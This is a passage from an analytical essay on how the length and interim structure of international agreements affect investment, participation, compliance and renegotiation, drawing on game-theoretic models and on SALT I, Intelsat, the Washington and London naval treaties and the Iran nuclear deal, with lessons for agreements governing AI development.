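Much of the damage comes from what happens if the new negotiation fails. If the old limits stay in force until the parties agree on new ones, a country that has not invested will struggle to meet them and will badly need a new deal, which weakens its bargaining position. In Harstad's model this gives every country a reason to invest, and suitably strict initial limits restore investment to the best level even in a short treaty. Harstad contrasts world trade, where existing agreements remained in force after the Doha Round broke down, with climate policy, where the first Kyoto Protocol limits were due to expire in 2012 with nothing to replace them if negotiators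 failed.

### How a short agreement can attract members

The harm that short agreements cause can also help recruit members. Each country has a reason to stay out of a treaty against a shared danger, because it can benefit from the others' restraint without joining. In one standard model, at most three countries join, no matter how many there are.

To see why, suppose that each unit of restraint by one country is worth 1 to every other country, and that the country restraining itself loses half the square of the amount. Members choose what is best for the group, so in a group of four each provides 3 units. A member gains 9 from the other three and loses 4.5 from its own restraint, for a net gain of 4.5. If it leaves, the remaining three provide only 2 units each, but the leaver gains 6 and loses nothing, so it is better off outside. In a group of three, a country gets 2 whether it stays or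 leaves, so no member gains by leaving and the group can hold together.

*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) adds investment to this kind of model and lets the members choose how long the treaty lasts. If an expected member stays out, the others can sign a long treaty without it, or sign a short one and hope that it joins next time. A short treaty reduces their investment, so they choose it only when the missing country's participation matters enough to justify that loss. Members that invest less also emit more, which harms the country outside, so the prospect of a short treaty makes joining more attractive. If this threat works, a large group signs a long treaty.

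The size of the effect depends heavily on how steeply the net cost of investment rises compared with the loss from going short of energy. If the two rise equally steeply and countries give the next period 90 percent of the weight of the present one, a stable group can have up to 21 members by the formulas in Harstad's 2024 chapter. If the cost rises twice as steeply as the loss, the group can have only four, because hold-up is less damaging and the threat of a short treaty therefore deters fewer countries from staying out.

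The order of events matters too. Harstad reports that when Eichner and Kollenbach changed the timing so that short agreements caused no hold-up, the small groups returned. Helm and Schmidt found that participation can also be low if countries invest before deciding whether to join. That is a serious limitation for AI, because the leading developers have already invested heavily.

The threat also works only if the absent state wants the others to restrain themselves and invest. That is a reasonable assumption for climate change, since everyone benefits from lower emissions. But a state that stays out of an AI agreement to gain a military lead might be pleased to see its rivals sign a short, weak one.

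### How well the assumptions fit a new technology

The countries in Harstad's model differ only in the technology they own, which is why they share the burden so evenly. If a dominant power were asked to concede more because it had invested more, it could refuse. Fearon's model allows for unequal parties. The state that loses less by waiting can hold out longer and tends to get the terms it wants, though a short treaty limits how long it benefits from them.

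Shifts in power are harder to deal with. Tingley, a political scientist, describes a state that expects to become weaker and cannot trust its rival's promise not to exploit this. The more such a state cares about the future, the more reason it has to choose conflict now, despite the losses. A short treaty does little to reassure this state because the negotiation it fears comes sooner.

The kind of investment matters even more. Wind power lowers the cost of cutting emissions, so other countries can ask its owner for deeper cuts. Other investments make it easier to do without the treaty, as a new, partly idle data centre would under a cap on AI training. The data centre would improve its owner's bargaining position in the next round, so a short treaty could encourage countries to build too many, and even to race each other before it expires. Harstad's 2024 chapter makes a similar distinction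 for "brown" technology such as drilling equipment, which raises the temptation to break emission limits. An agreement may have to restrict that technology as well as the emissions.

Harstad's results on length also assume that countries obey the limits. In Fearon's model a state can cheat for a while before the other notices, and this delay matters more under a short treaty. Suppose a cheater gains 10 a year until the other side detects it, then loses 15 a year for the rest of the term because cooperation has collapsed. If detection takes three years, cheating at the start of a five-year treaty gains 30 and loses 30, so the threat of collapse barely deters it. Under a fifty-year treaty the loss would be 705. If inspectors could detect cheating within a year, the gain under the five-year treaty would be 10 and the loss 60, so the shorter treaty would also deter cheating.

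The hold-up problem is weaker for technology that ages quickly. A wind farm that keeps 95 percent of its value each year has 77 percent left after five years, so its owner has a lot to lose in the next negotiation. Equipment that loses half its value each year has only 3 percent left by then. Computer chips are probably closer to the second case. Knowledge of how to test a dangerous system, or a trained body of inspectors, could last much longer.

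There is little direct evidence on how much hold-up matters between states. Harstad points out that we have only two observations of a global climate agreement, the Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement. The Kyoto Protocol's first set of limits covered five years. For the second, governments disagreed over whether it should cover five years or eight, and chose eight largely so that the limits would run until the Paris pledges took effect. This sensibly avoided a gap, but it gives no sign that they were thinking about investment. The Danish case shows that governments do use a country's past investment against it in negotiations, but it doesn't show that Denmark, or anyone watching, invested less as a result.

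### Paying for verification and safety research

Fearon argues that states bargain seriously only if they expect to be able to enforce the agreement. From the early 1960s, satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union observe each other without inspectors on the ground, which made it possible to negotiate limits on missiles and missile defences. This suggests that governments should pay for verification before they have a treaty. They should not spend less on it for a short treaty, because violations have to be detected faster.

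A short treaty makes spending on an inspection system harder to justify. A system that costs 500 to build works out at 100 a year over a five-year treaty and 10 a year over a fifty-year one. Governments will be more willing to pay if the equipment and staff can serve a later treaty or have other uses, as reconnaissance satellites did.

Hold-up could also affect verification. A state that has equipped its data centres for inspection can accept closer inspection at little extra cost, so the others may demand it in the next round of negotiations. If all the parties fund a joint inspectorate and install the same equipment, no party can make further concessions much more easily than the rest.

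States also have a reason to let others pay for safety research, because once a developer publishes a better way to test AI systems, competitors can use it too. In Harstad's models, a treaty should last longer and set stricter limits when one country's investment greatly benefits others. If the parties can accept only a short treaty, they could also commit to research spending in it. Harstad's 2010 paper shows that countries reach the best outcome if they can make binding promises about both emissions and investment. The parties could also subsidize one another's investment, with larger subsidies when the treaty is short or close to its end.

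It is hard to check that the money goes where it should. In an early draft of *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, Harstad (2009) quotes the economists Rolf Golombek and Michael Hoel, who warn that a government could do less research than it promised and report other spending as research. Misreporting would be easy in AI research, because work that makes a system more reliable often makes it more useful too. Payments into a common research fund would be easier to verify than a national laboratory's safety budget.

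How much hold-up discourages safety research also depends on how the parties set the next limits. A country with plenty of wind power gets a stricter emission limit because it can cope with one. But a developer that can show its systems are safe might get a looser limit, so its research would improve its position in the next negotiation. If the parties agree to this rule when they sign a short treaty, the prospect of renegotiation could encourage safety research.

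## Interim agreements that start before the final terms are settled

An interim agreement sets rules that apply at once and commits the parties to negotiate the rules that will replace them. In international law, a promise to negotiate does not oblige anyone to reach an agreement. If the talks take a long time, much therefore depends on whether the interim rules lapse on a set date or stay in force until the parties agree on something else.

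The United States made interim agreements with both its allies and a rival within eight years. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with its allies on interim terms that would last until final ones replaced them. The members put the final terms in place three years later than planned. In 1972 the United States agreed with the Soviet Union to freeze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The two countries signed a second agreement, but it never entered into force.

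### The 1972 missile freeze

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and covered both long-range nuclear missiles and the defences that might shoot them down. The Soviet Union wanted to settle defences first. The United States, which had stopped adding launchers while the Soviet Union was building them quickly, insisted on limiting both. In May 1971 the two governments compromised by agreeing to negotiate a full treaty on defences together with some first measures on offensive weapons. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the results, known as SALT I, in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty on defences had no end date, while the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles was to last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner.

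The two sides' interests in missile defence were fairly clear. Neither had a system that could stop a large attack, and each expected to need more missiles if the other tried to build one. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two sites, with up to 100 interceptor launchers per site, and in 1974 the parties reduced this to one site each.

Offensive forces were much harder to compare. The Soviet Union had more missile launchers, while the United States had more bombers and was ahead in MIRVs, a technology that lets one missile carry several warheads to different targets. The negotiators could not agree how to weigh these advantages or whether to count American aircraft based in Europe.

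The Interim Agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. It barred new fixed launchers on land, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950, but to reach those ceilings each had to retire an older launcher for every new one. After those retirements, the freeze allowed the Soviet Union roughly 2,350 launchers in all and the United States 1,710.

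The interim agreement left limits on bombers and on the number of warheads per missile to the next agreement. This was a serious omission because both countries could, and did, multiply their warheads without adding launchers.

The Interim Agreement's short term made its unequal numbers easier for the United States to accept. When Congress approved the agreement, Senator Henry Jackson persuaded it to ask that no permanent treaty hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. In 1974 Brezhnev and Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, agreed to aim for a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side. So the interim numbers did not set the kind of precedent that, Fearon argues, makes states fight over even a short deal.

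### How long the two agreements lasted

The United States tried to use the permanent treaty to ensure that a fuller agreement followed the temporary one. On 9 May 1972 its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, formally stated that American supreme interests could be in jeopardy if the two countries had no fuller agreement on offensive arms within five years. Smith added that such jeopardy would be a basis for withdrawing from the ABM Treaty. The wording matched the treaty's withdrawal clause, which let a party leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

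The five years ended on 3 October 1977 without a fuller agreement. Shortly before, each government had announced that it would keep to the limits while the talks continued. The United States did not act on Smith's warning. In November 1977 the two countries held the first scheduled review of the ABM Treaty and agreed that it was working well and needed no amendment. By then the Americans valued the treaty for its own sake, so leaving it would have hurt them as well as the Soviets.

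Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It set the equal ceiling of 2,400, which was to fall to 2,250, and would have run until the end of 1985. The treaty already faced strong opposition in the Senate. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the senators to postpone their vote, and they never held it. Both countries still kept broadly to the main limits for several years. In May 1986 Ronald Reagan, who accused the Soviet Union of violations, announced that the United States would no longer base its decisions on the SALT limits, and in November it exceeded them.

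The ABM Treaty remained in force until June 2002, six months after George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal. Bush argued that the country needed defences against terrorists and hostile states that might acquire missiles. His reason was unrelated to the link Smith had drawn in 1972, since START was by then limiting offensive forces. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake. The day after it took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a later offensive-arms treaty that had not entered into force.

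The five-year limits influenced both governments for nearly fourteen years, and the treaty of unlimited duration lasted a little under thirty. Both lasted about as long as the two governments thought mutual restraint was worthwhile.

The written terms still made a difference. After 1977 the offensive limits were only a political commitment, and Reagan could drop them with an announcement. To leave the ABM Treaty, Bush had to give six months' notice and state the reasons. That gave Russia time to prepare, although it did not change the outcome. The comparison does not show that permanence kept the ABM Treaty alive longer, because the two agreements covered different weapons, and for much of the period neither country had a missile defence worth building on a large scale, so the treaty required them to give up little.

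### What the Intelsat founders did not know

Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962. It created Comsat, a private company that was to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries, but nobody had worked out how they would cooperate. For about a year, William Gilbert Carter was the only State Department official working full time on international space communications. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985), he recalled that behind the generous language of the Act "there really was no plan at all". When Britain and Canada asked for talks a few weeks after the Act passed, some of Carter's colleagues wanted to refuse because they did not know what to say.

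The technology was unsettled too, since Comsat had not decided between synchronous satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, and a larger number of satellites at medium altitude. No one knew how much each country would use the system, so the negotiators estimated this mainly from forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic in 1968. An American proposal in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* later described those data as preliminary and incomplete. They did not properly account for uses other than telephone calls, or for places that would get modern communications for the first time.

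There was less uncertainty about relative power, because everyone expected the balance to shift in the same direction. The State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a collection of diplomatic documents, includes a position paper for talks with the Europeans in Rome in February 1964. In it, American officials noted that Europe was several years from launching a communications satellite on its own rockets, and much further from a competing system. They also thought American bargaining power might be at its peak in those early years, while the United States had a monopoly.

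### What they fixed and what they put off

The interim agreement opened for signature and entered into force on 20 August 1964. It gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). The founders estimated the costs at $200 million. The United States had a quota of 61 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each.

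New members would reduce the founders' quotas in proportion, but together could hold no more than 17 percent. The American share could therefore not fall below

61 × 0.83 = 50.63 percent.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives slightly different figures for the United States' share, 60.1 percent at the start and a minimum of 50.5 percent. However, the quotas in the treaty's annex add up to exactly 100 percent with the United States at 61.

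The United States had a permanent majority and could have decided everything alone, so the founders listed fourteen matters that needed wider support, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches. To pass, a proposal on one of these matters needed a total vote at least 12.5 points above the largest member's own. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so at first the United States also needed at least 4 points from Europe, which Britain, France or West Germany could each supply. For certain urgent matters about the early system, the margin dropped to 8.5 points if the committee had not decided within sixty days, and the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan were then just enough. Europe acting together could therefore delay these urgent decisions but not block them. Nothing on the list could pass without the United States.

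The founders left the permanent structure of the organisation for later. Under Article IX, the governing committee had to report on it by 1 January 1969 and to consider, among other options, continuing as before. The United States had to convene a conference within three months of the report. The parties were to aim for final terms in force by 1 January 1970, but under Article XV the interim terms stayed in effect until final ones replaced them. Comsat would manage the system in the meantime.

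### Whether the promise of a second stage brought Europe in

In their Forethought report, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill propose Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. They argue that Intelsat's founders agreed so quickly partly because the agreement was interim. In their view, Europe accepted American control and terms that favoured the United States because the United States promised to negotiate new terms later, when Europe expected to be stronger.

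The position paper for the Rome talks supports this view. In it, American officials predicted that the Europeans would mainly want to prevent an indefinite American monopoly, and would press for assurances about the final organisation. The officials wrote that such assurances "may be the price that they demand" for letting Comsat manage the interim system. Article IX contains such assurances.

But a simpler explanation is that Europe had no alternative. Forethought reports that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and decided to get the best deal they could. Europe's first successful launcher, Ariane, did not fly until 1979. European governments might well have signed without any promise of a second stage of negotiations.

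Europe's weakness explains why it dealt with the United States, but not why it joined as an investor. European countries could have rented channels on American satellites instead, and several had shown interest in doing so. They also had transatlantic telephone cables and plans for more. They had some leverage, since a global network needed ground stations on their territory and international agreement on radio frequencies. The Americans wanted European participation to make the system commercially viable. Comsat preferred to negotiate with each country separately, but the Americans found that the Europeans had formed a common front and would not do so.

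The promise of a second stage probably helped, but nobody can say how much. The position paper's prediction was made before the main negotiations, and it is weaker evidence than a European government's statement that it would otherwise have stayed out. The Europeans also obtained the right to use inventions from Intelsat contracts free of charge in work for the system, and when bids were comparable, the managers were to spread contracts among the members roughly in line with their quotas. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a temporary arrangement let the United States obtain more control than Europe would have conceded permanently.

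The bargain depended on the two sides caring about different periods. The Americans wanted to make the early decisions, above all the choice of satellite, because synchronous satellites suited developing countries, where the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. The Europeans cared more about the later years, when they would have an industry of their own. Forethought acknowledges that the same trade might not appeal to a leader that expects its advantage to grow, which would matter for a two-stage AI agreement.

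### Negotiating the final terms

The United States started the second stage early by submitting a proposal to the governing committee in October 1967. It wanted to keep most of the existing structure. The committee delivered its report in December 1968, and the conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969.

Leonard Marks, the first head of the American delegation, thought one meeting would be enough. The talks took 27 months, according to Abbott Washburn, who later chaired the delegation and the conference (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, 1985). A compromise package from Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970, and a smaller package settled the remaining disputes in May 1971. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) opened for signature that August and took effect in February 1973.

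| | Interim terms (1964) | American proposal (1967) | Final terms (1971) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member's vote | No cap; 61 percent at the start | At most 50 percent | At most 40 percent |
| Major decisions | 12.5 points more than the largest vote | Two-thirds of the votes | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all but three governors |
| Manager | Comsat | A single manager much like Comsat | Comsat for six years under contract, then a director general |
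| Meeting of all members | None | Yearly, with investment shares counting in decisions | One vote per country |

The voting rules ended the American veto. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could stop the others from reaching two-thirds, but a decision could also pass if all but three governors supported it. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors to help it block a decision.

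The members also argued for weeks about separate satellite systems. Rein and Frank (1989), in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, write that the interim members had essentially undertaken not to authorise competitors. The Europeans wanted the option of a regional system. Under the final terms, a country planning a separate international system had to consult the other members to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, but the members' findings were only recommendations. The United States had resisted separate systems, yet by 1985 its regulators were approving private competitors. Washburn pointed out that the lack of sanctions left the United States free to do so.

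### Why the United States gave up control

Intelsat's interim terms had no end date, so the United States could have kept its majority by refusing every proposal. In Koremenos's model, a state that is doing well under an agreement bargains seriously only when the agreement is about to expire, so the model doesn't explain why the United States bargained seriously over Intelsat.

A shift in technology is not enough to explain it, because the United States still controlled the rockets Europe needed in 1971 and used them as leverage. That January, Under Secretary of State U. Alexis Johnson wrote to Comsat's president about European requests for launches. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, he explained that the United States would commit in advance to launching a regional satellite only if two-thirds of Intelsat's members approved the project. Johnson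 saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a majority if the United States claimed that the project would do Intelsat significant harm. So the Americans were giving up formal votes while keeping considerable practical influence.

Washburn gave a different reason for the concessions. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended, and Comsat's managers accepted that an organisation of that size could not remain an American one. They also expected the American share of traffic, and with it the American vote, to shrink as other countries' use grew faster. Washburn had been the chief American negotiator and was writing fourteen years later, so he probably described the result favourably. He thought Comsat's chairman, James McCormack, took the outcome as something of a personal defeat. But Washburn's explanation is plausible, because the United States had founded Intelsat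 largely to win goodwill around the world, and it could hardly do that by keeping control against the wishes of nearly every other member.

The final terms also became outdated. Washburn said in 1985 that the negotiators had apparently foreseen "just about everything", but Intelsat's general counsel, Wear (1995), wrote in *INTELSAT* that the agreements did not anticipate the revolution in telecommunications. For example, Intelsat had to charge all users the same rate for the same type of service, while its competitors could offer discounts and pick the most profitable routes. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

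### What made the second stage work

The required report and conference partly served the purpose of an expiry date, because they obliged the United States to open negotiations on terms it had little reason to change. The report also had to be "fully representative of all shades of opinion", so the Americans could not use their majority on the committee to keep other members' proposals from the conference. The committee and the United States met both deadlines. But no deadline could force the parties to agree, and they missed their target for the final terms by more than three years. The satellites kept running during the delay because the interim terms remained in force.

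SALT I contained only a general promise to continue active negotiations. More procedural requirements would probably have made little difference, since the two governments did negotiate and sign a second agreement. They were also military rivals, while the Intelsat members were mostly allies or customers who all wanted the service to continue.

The Intelsat founders had also settled some principles in advance. The final terms had to protect members' investments, give all parties a chance to help shape general policy, and keep membership open to every country in the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations body for telecommunications. Protecting investments reduced the danger of hold-up, because a member could pay for satellites in 1965 without fearing that the others would take its share in 1971. The principle that all parties could help shape policy made it difficult for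 the United States to insist on the existing committee as the only decision-making body, because countries with small quotas had no seat on it unless they formed a group.

No single member could hold up the final agreement, because the conference could settle disputed points by a two-thirds majority and the agreement took effect once two-thirds of the members had signed it. A proposed American paper in English (1969), in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*, argued that the new terms could replace the old ones even if some members refused to join, as long as those members received a fair financial settlement. Comsat's six-year contract made the change easier for the side that was losing control by giving the company until 1979 to hand over its work.

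The United States also had a domestic advantage in the Intelsat negotiations. Rein and Frank explain that Congress had authorised them in the 1962 Act, so the president could conclude the final terms as an executive agreement with the same force as a treaty. SALT II, by contrast, needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate after the negotiators had finished, and by then relations with the Soviet Union had collapsed.

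## What happens as an expiry date approaches

When obligations end on a known date, each party may wonder whether the others will still comply in the final months. Game theorists have a simple argument that they will not, and that noncompliance will begin long before the end.

### The end-game argument

Suppose two rivals sign a five-year arms limit. In a year when both comply, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one complies, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If both break the limit, each gets 1, the same as with no treaty.

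If both states complied for all five years, each would get 15. But in year five neither has any future cooperation to lose, so each does better by breaking the limit, whether the other complies (5 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0). Both can foresee this in year four. Since complying then would not change what happens in year five, they have no reason to comply in year four either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to years three, two and one, so both states break the limit every year and each gets 5 in total.

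Rivals sign fixed-term treaties that no court can enforce, which the argument would rule out if taken literally, because its assumptions seldom all hold. One assumption is that cooperation will certainly stop on the expiry date. If the states may instead renew for five years, renewal would bring each of them 15 instead of 5, and a violation would destroy this chance. Breaking the limit in year five would then gain a state 2 and put 10 at risk, so it should comply if it sees more than a one-in-five chance of renewal. The second term needs some prospect of a third, or cooperation would unravel in the same way.

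Reputation can also hold cooperation together. Let p be the probability that the rival will honour the limit for as long as the first state does, and suppose that otherwise it will break the limit at once. With two years left, the first state could comply now and break the limit in the final year. That plan is worth 8 against an honourable rival and 1 against a dishonourable one, while breaking the limit immediately is worth 6 and 2. Waiting is better if

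8p + (1 − p) > 6p + 2(1 − p),

which means that p must be above one-third. With five years left, a chance above one in nine is enough. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small doubt of this kind can sustain cooperation until near the end of a long game, because even a selfish player gains by seeming honourable. In experiments that Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker published in 1986, people playing a series of ten-round games typically cooperated until the last few rounds. With experience they began to defect earlier.

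The example also depends on a violation bringing an immediate benefit. A battleship took about four years to build, so a navy that started one in a treaty's last year would gain only a head start, and its rivals would probably see the hull. A limit on AI training would be more vulnerable to a late violation, because a developer that already had the chips could complete a prohibited training run within months.

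### Building up before the date

Even a state that does not intend to cheat may arm before an expiry date. Unlike the investments that suffer from hold-up, a larger fleet or more shipyards will strengthen its position in the next negotiation. When all the parties build up, their advantages largely cancel out and they have wasted the money.

Much of this preparation is legal. A state can build up to a limit it has not reached, build what the treaty does not restrict, or prepare designs and factories. Finke expects AI developers to do something similar if they are confident that the parties will not renew an agreement. The parties might then have to restrict these preparations too, which would make enforcement harder. Finke adds that an expiry date gives everyone who wants to influence renewal the same moment to act.

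### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning larger fleets while their economies struggled. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and scrap many of those they had. The three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy on 6 February 1922.

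The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, such as two new British ships, the parties could not begin building capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921.

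The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923 and had no expiry date. Any party could end it by giving two years' notice, but not before 31 December 1936. In Finke's summary, Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, but it actually did so less than thirteen years after signing.

The drafters seem to have expected the treaty to last longer than its minimum term. Their schedule for replacing old ships ran until 1942, when the United States and Britain would each have fifteen modern capital ships and Japan nine. They also planned a conference about eight years after the treaty took effect to consider changes in technology.

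### How the rivalry moved to cruisers

The treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers. Other warships could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but the treaty did not limit their number. *Warships After Washington* describes how the pause in battleship building shifted emphasis to large cruisers. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined.

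In 1927 the three powers met in Geneva to limit these ships too, but the talks failed. Britain wanted to keep 70 cruisers, the Americans wanted to extend the Washington ratio, and Japanese admirals wanted 70 percent of American strength instead of 60.

The difference between 60 and 70 percent mattered to Japan because its planners thought an attacking fleet needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. The American fleet would be 1.67 times as strong as Japan's at 60 percent, but only 1.43 times as strong at 70 percent.

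The powers tried again in London in 1930, after the stock market crash had made savings more attractive. The resulting treaty, reproduced as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause in capital ships through 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed on limits for smaller warships:

| Tons allowed | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan's share of the American figure |
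|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

To soften Japan's limit of 60 percent of American heavy cruiser tonnage, the United States agreed to delay building its last three heavy cruisers. Japan would have about 72 percent in 1935, when the powers were due to negotiate again, but its share could fall to 60 percent by 1938. Japan would therefore negotiate from its strongest relative position, and it could expect to lose ground afterwards if the terms stayed the same.

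Under Article 21, any of the three could exceed its limits if it judged that an outside power's shipbuilding threatened its security, and the other two could then add ships in proportion. This is close to a relaxation condition, although each state decided for itself whether it had been met.

Unlike the Washington treaty, most of the London treaty was set to expire on a fixed date, 31 December 1936. The parties were to meet in 1935 to draft a replacement. They agreed that nothing in the treaty would prejudice any party's position at that meeting, to try to stop the treaty's numerical limits from becoming the kind of precedent Fearon describes.

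### Japan's notice and the last two years

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it in 1936. *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), a German record of treaties, reprints the letter from Ambassador Hirosi Saito. Saito explained in an accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed.

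In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1934), accepted that any nation could decline to renew a treaty, and pointed out that the limits would apply for two more years, during which the powers could still negotiate. Their last conference ran from 9 December 1935 to 26 March 1936 (U.S. State Department, *London Naval Conference, 1935*). Japan demanded the same upper limit for the three largest navies, and its delegates walked out on 15 January 1936 when the others refused.

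None of the three largest navies began a new capital ship before the treaty ended, even though the end-game argument would lead one to expect a rush of violations in those two years. Japan had cheated well before then, as some of its cruisers from the 1920s exceeded 10,000 tons.

Preparation was much more common. Britain laid the keel of the battleship *King George V* on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty ended. Japan had started designing the *Yamato* in 1934 and laid it down in November 1937. At about 64,000 tons, it was nearly twice the treaty's limit. The *King George V* entered service in October 1940 and the *Yamato* in December 1941, so the long building time protected the other powers from a sudden change.

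The United States was still below its treaty limits when, in 1934, Congress approved more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft, to be built over eight years. In a despatch reproduced by ibiblio, an American diplomat urged the country to reach the agreed ratio with Japan "in fact" as well as in principle, because its diplomats could not otherwise expect to be heard. This was an argument for bargaining from strength, but Japan's behaviour had given the United States other reasons to build.

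### Why the naval treaties collapsed

The end date does not explain much by itself. The United States, Britain and France faced the same date, and in March 1936 they signed a new treaty that kept limits on the size of ships and guns but not on their number. Japan had already given two years' notice of leaving the League of Nations, which had no end date. A permanent treaty with a withdrawal clause would probably not have kept Japan in either.

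The ratio was a real grievance for Japan. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, years of negotiation had made fleets a measure of national status as well as safety, so Japan demanded equality, which Britain and the United States would not grant. The treaties had no procedure for adjusting the ratio as countries' power changed. Even with one, the three might not have agreed on a figure, because by 1934 Japan wanted equality rather than the 70 percent it had sought earlier.

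Japan had accepted roughly the same ratio in 1930, so something else must explain why it then left. Domestic politics explains much of it. In 1930 Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, with the Emperor's support, pushed the London treaty through against the wishes of the naval chief of staff, Kanji Kato. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* recounts that Kato tried to have the Emperor block it, and that the navy later claimed the signing had violated the Emperor's supreme command. A gunman shot Hamaguchi later that year, and he eventually died of his wounds. Over the next few years Kato's faction drove the treaty's supporters from influential positions in the navy.

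Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that opposing the limits was rational for the navy, whose job was to prepare for war. The failure lay in a political system that let the navy impose this view on the government. Trotter (2008) writes in *Tentative Steps for an Anglo-Japanese Rapprochement in 1934* that by 1934 the Japanese government "could not afford to renew the treaties".

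The other powers did little to prevent the break. American and British leaders thought they would win an arms race, and they staked less prestige on the 1935 conference than their predecessors had in 1930. Government spending on ships had also become more attractive because it seemed to help economies recover from the Depression.

The dates probably affected when the break came more than whether it came. They gave the treaties' opponents something to organise around, as Finke predicts for AI. *Return to great power competition* describes a public relations campaign in which the Japanese navy began speaking for itself in mid-1933, about eighteen months before the deadline for notice.

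### The staggered dates in the Iran deal

The parties to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set several end dates instead of one. Iran agreed to limit its enrichment of uranium, which can produce fuel for reactors or, at much higher levels, material for bombs. In return, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to ease sanctions. The deal was a political commitment, but the United Nations Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231. Some of its periods ran from 18 October 2015 and others from 16 January 2016, when Iran had completed its first steps and the main sanctions relief began.

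| Date | What was due to end |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The United Nations embargo on conventional arms |
| October 2023 | United Nations restrictions on ballistic missiles |
| October 2025 | Resolution 2231, including the procedure for restoring sanctions |
| January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 older centrifuges for enriching uranium |
| January 2031 | The caps on enrichment (3.67 percent) and on the stockpile (300 kilograms) |
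| January 2036 | Special monitoring of centrifuge parts |
| January 2041 | Special monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |
| None | Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons |

Staggering expiry dates should slow any unraveling, because when one restriction ends the parties still have others to lose. But the order of expiry also matters. The procedure for restoring sanctions was due to end more than five years before the main limits on enrichment, so Iran would have faced a weaker deterrent in the last years of those limits.

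Critics said that the deal only postponed the problem. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United States Congress in March 2015 that a decade was very short in the life of a nation, and that Iran would then be free to build a large enrichment programme. Barack Obama conceded in an interview that by the thirteenth to fifteenth year, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb might shrink almost to zero. But he argued that the deal would keep that time, which was two or three months when he spoke, at a year or more for over a decade. Supporters added that a future president would still have every option that was available in 2015, and would know more about Iran's programme.

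The value of this delay depended on how governments used it, and they had much less of it than planned. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, citing the expiry dates as one of his reasons. None of the dates had arrived, and international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the main limits. Iran passed the stockpile limit in July 2019, about three and a half years after sanctions relief began, and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by April 2021. We therefore can't tell from this case whether Iran would have rushed to build a bomb as the limits expired. The withdrawal does show that an expiry date can undermine support for an agreement years in advance, if one party's next government considers the term too short.

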